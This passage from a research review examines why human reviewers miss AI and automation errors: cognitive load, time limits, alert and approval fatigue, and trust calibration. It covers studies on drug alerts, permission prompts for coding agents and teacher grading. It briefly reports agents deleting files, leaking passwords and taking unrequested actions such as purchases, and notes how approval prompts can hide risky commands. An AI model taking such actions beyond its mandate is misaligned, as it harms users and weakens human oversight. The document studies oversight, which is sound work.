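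Each student worked through nine patient cases, each with one drug that was dangerous for that patient. Six cases listed three medicines, and the other three listed eight, with more symptoms, test results and allergies. In three of the shorter cases, the software interrupted students while they were looking up a drug and made them calculate a dose before continuing. The alerts were correct in some cases, switched off in others, and faulty in the rest, where they missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one.

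Lyell and colleagues found that neither the longer lists nor the interruptions made the faulty alerts more harmful. The table shows the share of students who made each error.

| | Three medicines | Three medicines, with interruption | Eight medicines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prescribed the dangerous drug, alerts off | 45.8% | 54.8% | 48.3% |
| Prescribed the dangerous drug, faulty alerts | 79.2% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
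| Dropped the safe drug, alerts off | 3.3% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Dropped the safe drug, faulty alerts | 69.2% | 59.5% | 64.2% |

With faulty alerts, students made slightly fewer errors of both kinds on the long lists than on the short ones, though the differences could easily be due to chance.

This evidence is limited. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous drug about as often on short lists as on long ones, so the longer lists had not made it noticeably harder to find. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that this limited their test of complexity. The interruptions were also mild, because students had no deadline and their half-finished orders were still on the screen when they returned. Some students never triggered the interruption, including 36 of the 120 in the cases without alerts, so the researchers had to exclude them from that comparison.

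Still, the longer lists did increase the load. In the 2018 paper, the researchers reported that students found the eight-medicine cases significantly more demanding. Students who made omission errors had experienced a lower load than those who made no error, which the overload hypothesis would not predict. The researchers found no such difference for commission errors.

Low effort could explain this, because a student who assumes that the software will catch any problem may find the task easy and miss the dangerous drug. But people's ratings of load can reflect what happens during a task as well as how hard they tried. A student who discovers the drug has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it, and that extra work might explain the higher load.

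The software had also logged which drugs students looked up and for how long, which gave the researchers a measure of effort that did not depend on ratings. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) used these logs to compare students who made errors with those who did not, excluding cases with interruptions. If low effort caused the errors, the students who made them should have checked less.

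When alerts were faulty, students who did not open the reference page for the dangerous drug were more likely to prescribe it, and those who did not look up the safe drug were more likely to drop it. The alerts seem to have discouraged checking. Among students who opened the reference, those without alerts spent about 34% of their time on it, compared with 27% for those with faulty alerts and 18% for those with correct ones.

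However, low effort explains only some of the errors. Students who made an omission error spent 24.7% of their time on the reference, only slightly less than the 28.4% spent by those who did not. Students also often made errors after opening the right page. With faulty alerts, 46% of students missed the danger despite opening the page that described it, and so did 35% with no alerts. Of the students who looked up the drug named in a false alert, 45.9% dropped the drug anyway, although the page contradicted the alert. Some of them may have read the page without taking it in, as in the earlier experiments on commission errors. Others may have understood the page but trusted the alert more, or chosen to be cautious. The logs don't show which of these happened. Students also chose what to look up, so the more knowledgeable ones may have checked more.

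Judging by the logs, the longer lists also seem to have affected students, though not their error rate. With three medicines, the median case took 2 minutes 45 seconds, and students spent 33.6% of their time on the reference. With eight, the median case took 5 minutes 25 seconds, and that share fell to 19.5%. Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of 55 seconds of reading for three medicines and 63 seconds for eight, or about 18 seconds per medicine compared with 8. Students seem to have spread nearly the same amount of checking over more medicines.

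Surprisingly, less thorough checking did not lead to more errors. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that even the short lists may have been demanding enough to make students depend on the alerts, so longer lists could not increase errors much. That would fit the high error rates, but testing it would require a much easier condition than any in the experiment.

Other experiments have equally mixed results. Lyell and colleagues describe one by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored a system less well when the task was more complex. In the easier version, participants watched gauges with the danger zones marked, while in the harder one they read raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four kinds of measurement. Remembering these values strains working memory much more than a longer drug list does, because students can work through a list one drug at a time. But Goddard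 and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked family doctors to choose drugs for patients. Harder cases made the doctors less accurate when they had no advice, but did not make them more likely to follow wrong advice.

### A memory task on the side

Unlike a longer list, a second task takes attention away from the review. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) tested a light second task in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*. They asked 30 people to listen to short news clips and decide whether each voice belonged to a real newsreader or was an AI-generated copy. Participants judged 24 clips with no other task. While judging another 24, they also watched digits change on a screen every 0.8 seconds and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1.

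Participants were right about 68% of the clips without the digits and 66% with them, a difference well within chance (p = 0.6). But the experiment was small, and a rough calculation from the reported spread of scores suggests it could not rule out a true drop of about seven percentage points. The digit task was also easy. Only 11 of the 30 participants found it harder to judge the clips with the digits than without, while 13 noticed no difference and 6 found it easier.

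The averages may hide differences between people. Participants' scores on the fake clips varied more with the digit task (the standard deviation rose from 0.17 to 0.24). Some people may have coped well while others did not, but each person judged only about 12 fake clips per condition, so much of the variation would be noise anyway.

Gohsen and colleagues then played the same people eight news videos in which the newsreader was never visible. Accuracy rose to 75%, significantly higher than with audio alone. The researchers suggest that the pictures may have helped people concentrate. However, the videos always came last, after 48 audio clips, so practice could explain part of the improvement, although the rise in accuracy from 65% in the first half of the audio clips to 68% in the second was not statistically significant.

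Participants in this experiment judged AI-generated speech without advice from an AI. The results therefore concern how well people detect errors, and they cannot show whether load makes people depend more on advice.

The flight simulator result may have been different because its two tasks competed for the same sense. People can't look closely at a gauge and a steering target at the same time, but they can listen to a voice while watching digits. Gohsen and colleagues similarly suggest that recognising a cloned voice may need a different kind of attention from the memory task. A reviewer who reads an AI's report while answering written messages is more like the person in the simulator, since both tasks are visual.

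### Time limits and money

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith asked 302 online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were fake. The workers gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer, and then answered again. In the ordinary condition, they earned $0.50 for each right answer. In the payment condition, they also lost $0.80 for each wrong one. In the timed condition, they earned the bonus only if they finished within 30 seconds.

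The time limit lowered accuracy. It should have been generous, because people without a timer took about 30 seconds on average. People with the timer took only about 20 seconds and had time left over, so the timer itself seems to have caused some of the drop in accuracy by making them rush.

Haduong and Smith think that the rushed participants relied more on the AI, and one participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". The measures of reliance fit this less well, because relying more on the AI should raise RAIR and lower RSR, but both fell among people who also saw an explanation of the AI's verdict. That looks more like the erratic switching in the image experiment. Both changes could be due to chance, however, because the kind of pressure did not significantly predict RAIR or RSR in the statistical models. The experiment shows fairly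 clearly that people became less accurate under the time limit, but not whether they relied more on the AI.

The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Extra effort does little to help people who do not know what to look for. People working alone get only about 55% of these reviews right, and several participants said they were guessing.

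The AI was right about half of the 24 reviews, so the study was a harsh test of relying on it. Hurried people who copied the answers of a more accurate AI might have done well.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of luggage, with or without an automated aid. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter time lowered performance, just as it did for people with no aid. When the advice came after people had inspected the image themselves, the shorter time did not lower their performance. The timing of the advice therefore seems to matter under time pressure. But even with the aid, people mostly did worse than the aid alone would have.

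Time pressure may also affect some people more than others. Haduong and Smith cite a 2024 experiment in which Swaroop and colleagues gave laypeople a simplified medical task. They found that slowing down people who relied too much on the AI could improve their performance under time pressure. If time pressure does affect people differently, an average across all participants could hide a large effect on those who most need help.

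### Why help from a machine can mean more work

The experiments so far treat load as imposed on people, whereas an economic theory called rational inattention assumes that people choose how much attention to give. Because attention takes effort, they give a decision only as much as they think it is worth. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) uses this theory to work out what happens when a machine gives a person some of the relevant information without any effort on their part.

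In the simplest version, a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and λ is the cost of attention. Time pressure or a second task raises λ. The theory then implies that a person who examines a case will do so until they reach a certain level of confidence, s:

s = e^(1/λ) ÷ (1 + e^(1/λ))

A person does not examine a case if their confidence before looking at it is above a threshold, s. This threshold is 80% when λ is 0.72 and 95% when λ is 0.34.

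Suppose a hurried reviewer, with an s of 80%, has 1,000 applications to assess. An application is acceptable only if it passes two independent checks, and 40% of applications pass each one. On average 160 are acceptable and 840 are not, so before reading an application, the reviewer can be 84% sure it should fail. That is above 80%, so the reviewer rejects them all unread. They are right 84% of the time and never accept a bad application.

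Now a machine performs the first check perfectly. It rules out 600 applications and passes 400, of which 160 are acceptable. The reviewer can no longer be confident about these 400, so they start reading. They accept about 133, of which 27 are bad, and reject about 267, of which 53 are good. Their accuracy rises to 92%, but they work harder than before and now accept some bad applications, when previously they accepted none.

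The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two of the paper's main results. In the model, help from a machine always improves overall accuracy, but it can increase one kind of error and make people work harder. The extra work arises when people have the least attention to spare, because without the machine they would not have examined the cases. In this example, a reviewer with enough time to aim for 95% confidence would do less work with the machine, since it settles 600 cases they would otherwise have had to read.

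The machine in the model may give incomplete information but never wrong information, so the model cannot predict whether busy reviewers will catch an AI's mistakes, which is the central problem of review. It does show that a busy person may respond to an AI by working harder, and that a reviewer may accept more bad cases even as their decisions improve overall.

### Which kinds of load lower accuracy

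The evidence that reviewers miss errors is strongest when other tasks draw their eyes away from automation that seldom changes. In the flight simulator, this divided attention led to many omission errors. Tight time limits also lowered accuracy with hotel reviews and luggage, except when people inspected the luggage before they saw the advice. In one laboratory experiment with 34 people, ambiguous images made participants worse at telling right advice from wrong. A longer drug list, a short interruption and an easy memory task had no clear effect on errors in the experiments that tested them.

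The results on difficulty are the hardest to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues found that people resisted wrong advice much less on hard decisions about images, while Lyell and colleagues found no such effect with longer lists. One explanation is that the hard images made people much less accurate on their own and the longer lists did not. If so, load should matter only when it lowers a reviewer's ability to find the answer alone. The results for family doctors count against this explanation, because harder cases made the doctors less accurate on their own but didn't make them follow wrong advice more often.

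*Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026) is a larger registered trial that runs until February 2027 and has no published results yet. About 600 people in China and the United States will each solve eight reasoning problems with AI recommendations. The trial varies both the difficulty of the problems and whether the recommendation is right. If wrong recommendations, compared with right ones, reduce accuracy more on hard problems than on easy ones, that would support Zhang and colleagues. But "cognitive load" in the trial means problem difficulty, so the results will not show what happens when a reviewer has an ordinary case to decide and too many other things to do.

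## What do long queues and repeated approval requests do to reviewers?

Load can also build up over hundreds of reviews, even when each decision is easy. Most laboratory sessions are too short to show this, so much of the evidence comes from systems in everyday use. Clinics and hospitals have long recorded how staff respond to software alerts, and AI companies have begun to publish similar figures for people who approve AI agents' actions.

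### Why a high override rate is hard to interpret

Doctors and pharmacists override most drug alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of alerts about drug interactions. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023.

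The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people dismiss alerts because they get too many or too many are irrelevant, but researchers have rarely measured it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one specified a measure, the number of alerts. The override rate is a poor substitute because many overrides are correct, as when a doctor knows that a patient has safely taken two drugs together for years. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

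An override rate can also fall without anyone paying more attention. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant alerts. If the pharmacists had been overriding 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 of those 93, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, while treating each alert as before.

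*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's software stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions it flagged at its mandatory level, 54.2% at its warning level and only 1% at its reminder level. Ray and colleagues point out that if fatigue made people dismiss alerts blindly, they should dismiss every kind at a similar rate. The differences at this hospital therefore suggest that doctors used some judgement, but the levels probably also differ in how easily a doctor can get past them, which may explain part of the gap.

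Reviewers sometimes dismiss alerts quickly because of their timing more than tiredness. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* draws on interviews in which clinicians described dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Some said that useless alerts didn't fatigue them because they had stopped relying on them.

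### Overload or desensitisation

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is that clinicians are overloaded, with more information than they have the time or capacity to sort. The other is that they become desensitised, responding less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The researchers used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.27 million care reminders, such as a note that a vaccine was due, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

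Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. For each extra reminder per visit, the acceptance rate was 30% lower (for example, 14% instead of 20%). About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. For each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, the acceptance rate was 10% lower. The acceptance rate did not vary significantly with the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year.

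Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking acceptance of six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a reminder about flu vaccines for people over 65. That fall may have had another cause, because many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The researchers concluded that their data fit overload better than desensitisation.

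Six reminders are not many, though. In an earlier experiment that Ancker and colleagues cite, Embi and Leonard found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The New York clinicians also typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have grown used to reminders before the six new ones appeared.

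The records cannot show that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Nobody assigned clinicians to receive more or fewer reminders, and those who got more had different patients, whom the reminders may have suited less well. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted *more* reminders, which is the opposite of what overload predicts. The researchers suspect a hidden cause, such as patients who take many drugs, so differences between patients could have a large effect on acceptance.

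The finding on workload is also weaker than it sounds, because visits per year measure how much someone worked at these clinics rather than how rushed they were. A part-time doctor can be as hurried as a full-time one, and the records had no information on time pressure or interruptions.

No one judged which overrides were mistakes, either. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats for that patient, compared with 51.9% when they had first accepted it. This could equally reflect inattention or consistent judgment, because a reminder that did not suit a patient the first time may still not suit them later.

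### Approving what an AI agent does

Programmers now face a faster version of the same problem. A coding agent edits files and runs commands, and it may pause before a command for the user to allow or deny it. One session can involve hundreds of steps. Researchers and companies think users become less attentive as a result, and they call this approval fatigue.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports covered deleted projects, overwritten documents and leaked passwords, as well as flaws that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, so no review took place. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a request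 to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

The researchers conclude that too many uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything. This is plausible, but public reports don't reliably show how often review fails. A user who denies a dangerous command has no damage to report, so the collection leaves out most cases where review worked.

The reports also suggest that tiredness is only part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agent security, found that most approval prompts in deployed products show only the raw command on a single line. With so little information, even a well-rested, careful reviewer could miss the danger.

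### What programmers report about themselves

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. Another said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". A third felt that careful review defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time, because it meant clicking something every ten seconds. Practitioners said that time pressure, among other things, affected how closely they supervised agents.

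In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. But about 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected.

These answers are self-reported, and someone who approves requests without thinking is unlikely to notice it. Salerno and colleagues think their survey probably underestimates the share of people who have become less careful. Another of their results also casts doubt on the self-reports. In the survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood how their agent behaved, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts and social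 media, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general. People may also check less because they have learned which requests are safe, rather than because of fatigue.

### Letting people write their own rules

One way to reduce the number of prompts is to let people decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared this with two other designs. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel and errands. It attempted 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the user's request. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the request, and Yan calls these overreach.

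One group approved or denied every action. For another group, an AI model allowed 8 necessary actions and referred the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant. The last group first chose a rule (allow, ask each time or never allow) for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | AI model filters actions | User writes rules |
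| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach carried out | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the group that wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, and 14.5 points less than the group with the AI filter. Only the larger difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People allowed most of the necessary actions under all three designs, and writing rules did not reliably save time.

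The rules mostly failed because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left them to make most decisions during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that the assistant carried out in this group, participants had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Before the task, Yan had asked participants how an assistant should handle similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later got a prompt, and in 24 of those cases they approved the action.

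It is unclear why the people who had written rules approved more. Part of the reason may be that those who felt strongly about an action could block it with a "never" rule, which would leave less worried people to answer the prompts and raise the approval rate. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the group let through more overreach even when those automatic blocks count as refusals (60.4% against 40.3%). The gap also remains when one harmless-looking action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, is excluded; people then approved 32% of prompted overreach when they had to approve everything and 61% when they had written rules. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

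Fatigue is unlikely to explain the difference, because the people who answered the most prompts approved the least overreach and the whole study took about 11 minutes. The AI filter's fewer, more relevant prompts did not make people refuse more. Seven of its ten prompts concerned overreach, compared with seven of eighteen for people asked to approve everything, and the instructions said that the assistant would ask when it was unsure.

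Several features of the study limit how far the results apply. Participants had no real money or messages at stake. Some may have been happy to buy the $12 travel insurance they had not requested, so for them approving it was not a mistake. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar when only the original participants were counted. People in all three groups felt highly in control, so feeling in control does not show how much protection a design gives.

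### What company approval figures show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its requests, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later company announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the rate at 97% and suggested that many users were clicking through reflexively.

A high approval rate alone does not show that reviewers are careless, because most requests may be harmless. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a careful reviewer might refuse 9 of those and 21 harmless ones, while a careless reviewer might refuse 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the careless reviewer will usually catch none of the dangerous requests. Anthropic's automated checker was similarly selective. In the company's early tests, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by staff but stopped 83% of a small set of 52 real actions that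 had gone too far.

The 97% also leaves out actions that users had exempted from review. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with checks off. The company contrasts the 3% of permission requests that users refuse with the 39% of proposed plans they reject. The difference suggests that people can still push back. But they may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so the two rates do not measure the same kind of caution.

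A better test is to give people requests with a known right answer. Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Once per session, the firm replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

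The testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands early on, so they would have approved about 83% even if they had never got worse. That early failure matters more than the later fall to 5%, which looks like fatigue. The testers may have brought habits from their ordinary work, or they may not have cared much about a test environment that held none of their own projects. Anthropic also didn't say in its announcement whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. The study should be repeated independently, because Anthropic was using the results to promote an automated alternative to human approval.

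### Fatigue, habit or a reasonable response

Reviewers can approve more and check less over a long series of reviews for at least three reasons. Fatigue from sustained work leaves them less able or willing to make an effort. Habit leads them to click approve on a familiar prompt, even when they are well rested. Or they may be responding reasonably to experience, having checked many outputs and found little wrong.

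*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tries to separate such explanations using human reviews of code written by AI agents. Over time, reviewers approved more of the code and wrote 28% fewer comments on it. Reviewers whose approval rose more also tended to cut their comments more (a correlation of −0.56). The paper favours habit, arguing that people who had merely learned to trust the agent would approve more code but inspect it just as thoroughly.

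That assumption is doubtful. Under the theory of rational inattention from the previous section, a person who expects fewer errors should also spend less attention looking for them. Comments are also an imperfect measure of inspection. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would approve more of it and have less to comment on, however carefully they read it. The paper does accept that some of the reduced effort may be rational.

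Anthropic's test has the same ambiguity. By the fiftieth harmless prompt, a tester is more tired, has had more practice at clicking "approve", and has more evidence that the commands are safe. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating probability from past outcomes, shows how strong that evidence could be. For a tester who starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are, the estimated chance that the next one is dangerous is 1 in 7 after five safe commands and 1 in 52 after fifty.

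Researchers could tell the explanations apart by planting known errors at random points and then changing one condition at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone applies.

| Change | If the cause is fatigue | If the cause is habit | If it is a response to rare errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers take a proper break | They catch more errors | Little change | Little change |
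| The prompt looks different but contains the same information | Little lasting change | They catch more errors, at least for a while | Little change |
| Reviewers learn that errors have become more common | Little change unless they try harder | Little change at first | They check more and catch more errors |

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. This would be clearly better than counting overrides. However, all three explanations predict such a fall, so researchers would still need the experiments to find its cause. Measuring sensitivity (d′) would not identify the cause either, because people who check less become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, whatever their reason.

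The existing evidence fits a partly reasonable response better than general numbness. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, and programmers say they look harder at risky requests. But a response that is reasonable on average can still be wrong for the cases that matter most. If it takes 20 seconds to check a command properly and one command in 1,000 is dangerous, finding each dangerous command takes about five and a half hours of checking on average. That time is well spent if it prevents the deletion of a production database, but not if the worst outcome is a lost scratch file. In the file reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved damage that nobody could fully undo.

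## What does low trust do to accuracy?

A reviewer who distrusts an AI will usually reject more of its output, both wrong answers and right ones. The effect on accuracy therefore depends largely on how often the AI is right.

### The break-even point

Let p be the AI's accuracy, as before. Suppose that distrust raises the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects by Δr and lowers the share of right outputs that they accept by Δa. When there are only two possible answers, distrust improves accuracy if

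(1 − p) × Δr > p × Δa

The left side is the extra errors caught, and the right side is the extra correct outputs wrongly rejected. Solving for p gives the break-even point, Δr ÷ (Δr + Δa). Distrust improves accuracy if the AI is right less often than that.

In the earlier invented example, the attentive reviewer accepted 95% of correct outputs and rejected 50% of wrong ones, while the suspicious reviewer accepted 80% and rejected 79%. So Δa is 0.15, Δr is 0.29, and the break-even point is about 66%. If the AI were right 50% of the time instead of 90%, the suspicious reviewer would be right in 79.5% of cases and the attentive reviewer in 72.5%.

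Whether distrust makes reviewers more accurate depends on how they act on it. If they reject extra outputs at random, distrust helps only when the AI is right less than half the time. If they check more carefully and reject no extra correct outputs, it helps with any AI that makes mistakes.

Costs also move the break-even point. If accepting a wrong output is k times as bad as rejecting a right one, the left side of the condition has to be multiplied by k. For the same two reviewers, this gives:

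| How bad it is to accept a wrong output, compared with rejecting a right one | Suspicion pays if the AI is right less than |
| --- | --- |
| Half as bad | 49% of the time |
| Equally bad | 66% |
| Twice as bad | 79% |
| Five times as bad | 91% |
| Ten times as bad | 95% |

High stakes don't always justify suspicion. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the suspicious reviewer is the better choice only when accepting an error is more than about 51 times as bad as rejecting a correct output.

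In medicine, the harm from a mistake usually depends on what happens to the patient, not on whether the doctor agreed with the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, therefore assign separate weights to missed diseases and false alarms. A doctor should order a follow-up when the odds of disease exceed the weight of a false alarm divided by the weight of a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad, that means odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance of disease. The doctor should then overrule an AI's all-clear if the chance of disease seems higher than 10%, but overrule its warning only when at least 90% sure that the patient is healthy. A doctor who is equally suspicious of both will trust the warnings too little or the all-clears too much.

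### Dermatologists who trusted the AI more

The dermatology study described earlier shows this trade-off in doctors. Küper and colleagues told the 223 dermatologists at the start that the AI was about 80% accurate, but gave them no feedback on individual images until the end. The dermatologists seldom changed their answers, and those who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

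For each extra point of trust on a five-point questionnaire, the share of wrong answers they corrected after right advice was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share of right answers they kept after wrong advice was about 7 points lower. (Küper and colleagues write that trust explained 24.1% and 21% of the variation in these two measures. Their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%, so trust was a weak predictor of both.)

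More trust would raise accuracy slightly, because the AI was right about most of the images and doctors therefore had more chances to gain from trusting it. The average doctor had 6.2 wrong first answers that right advice could correct and 2.6 right ones that wrong advice could spoil. An extra point of trust would correct about 5% of those wrong answers, or 0.31 of an answer, and spoil about 7% of the right ones, or 0.18. The net gain is 0.13 of an image out of 24, or roughly half a percentage point of accuracy.

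More trust helped slightly because this AI was right more often than the doctors were, so the study does not support trusting AI in general. If the AI had been right less than about 70% of the time, the same extra trust would have reduced accuracy. That threshold is a rough estimate from rounded figures, and it assumes that the doctors' own skill and the two slopes stayed the same.

The study also cannot show that trust caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign doctors to trust the AI more or less. For example, doctors with more years in dermatology tended to trust it less, and they may have differed in other ways too.

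### Confidence scores and labels

Some researchers change the cues that people use to decide how much to trust an AI. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then also with a percentage for each option. In later stages, the AI also marked where the tumour might be. The AI was right about 81% of the time.

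Low scores made the clinicians more cautious. When the AI's top score was below 90%, they trusted its suggestion less than when they saw no scores (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale) and agreed with it less (by 0.19 points). They also spent about 50% longer on each image. Scores of 90% or more did not significantly raise trust, contrary to the paper's abstract.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. Rezaeian and colleagues report that high scores lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.02), which they attribute to overreliance, but that a much larger drop of 8.7 points for low scores was not significant (p = 0.675). The two p-values were probably swapped. As printed, they imply that the 1.5-point estimate was over thirty times as precise as the 8.7-point estimate, whereas swapping them makes the two about equally precise. If they were swapped, the clinicians were less accurate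 when the AI was unsure, which is unsurprising because those images were probably harder.

The clinicians also went through the stages in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the comparison. The experiment gives fair evidence that clinicians take low scores into account, but it does not show that doing so made them more accurate.

Another approach is to keep the output the same and change only who people think produced it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the other half that an algorithm had. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, with four of five answers correct, and others saw work that deserved 2, with only one correct. The teachers received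 a checklist showing which answers were correct, then gave their own mark.

Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. When the mark they reviewed was too harsh, teachers were 1.39 points off on average if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.59 if they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error for marks attributed to a colleague. When the mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference to teachers' accuracy.

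Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an algorithm had given them, even though they had general doubts about AI grading. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5, and they rated the algorithm lower than the human colleague on ability, fairness and other qualities.

The researchers suggest that a harsh mark makes an algorithm seem competent, so teachers defer to it, but their results conflict. Their analysis of causes links the AI label to higher perceived ability in the harsh case, but elsewhere they report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both cases. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking the work, so their marks may have influenced the ratings.

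Because the suggested mark was always wrong, the experiment could measure only overreliance.

### Where low trust comes from

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a person's. People are especially prone to it after seeing an AI make a mistake, which often makes them lose trust in it. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, this tendency appears in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. The 75% is a share of studies and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

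Early mistakes matter most because the reviewer has little other evidence. If an AI is right 90% of the time, about 41% of new reviewers will see at least one error in its first five outputs. By Laplace's rule, which the previous section also used, a reviewer who has seen one error in five outputs should put the chance that the next one is right at 5 in 7, or 71%. That estimate is reasonable given so few cases, but it is much too low for this AI. Küper and colleagues randomized the order of right and wrong advice for each doctor to keep early errors from skewing their results.

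More experience would normally correct a reviewer's estimate of the AI's accuracy. But a reviewer who overrides the AI and never learns the right answer gets no evidence that the override was a mistake. Low trust that began with bad luck can then last for years.

False alarms lower trust in a different way. In the "cry wolf" effect, people get so many false alerts that they stop responding even to true ones. Even an accurate system can cause this if real problems are rare. If 100 of 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, a system that flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones will produce 95 true alerts and 495 false ones, so 84% of its alerts will be false. A doctor who dismisses every alert will be right most of the time but will miss the 95 dangerous prescriptions the system flagged. That is acceptable only if missing a dangerous prescription is less than about five times as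 bad as needlessly dropping a safe drug.

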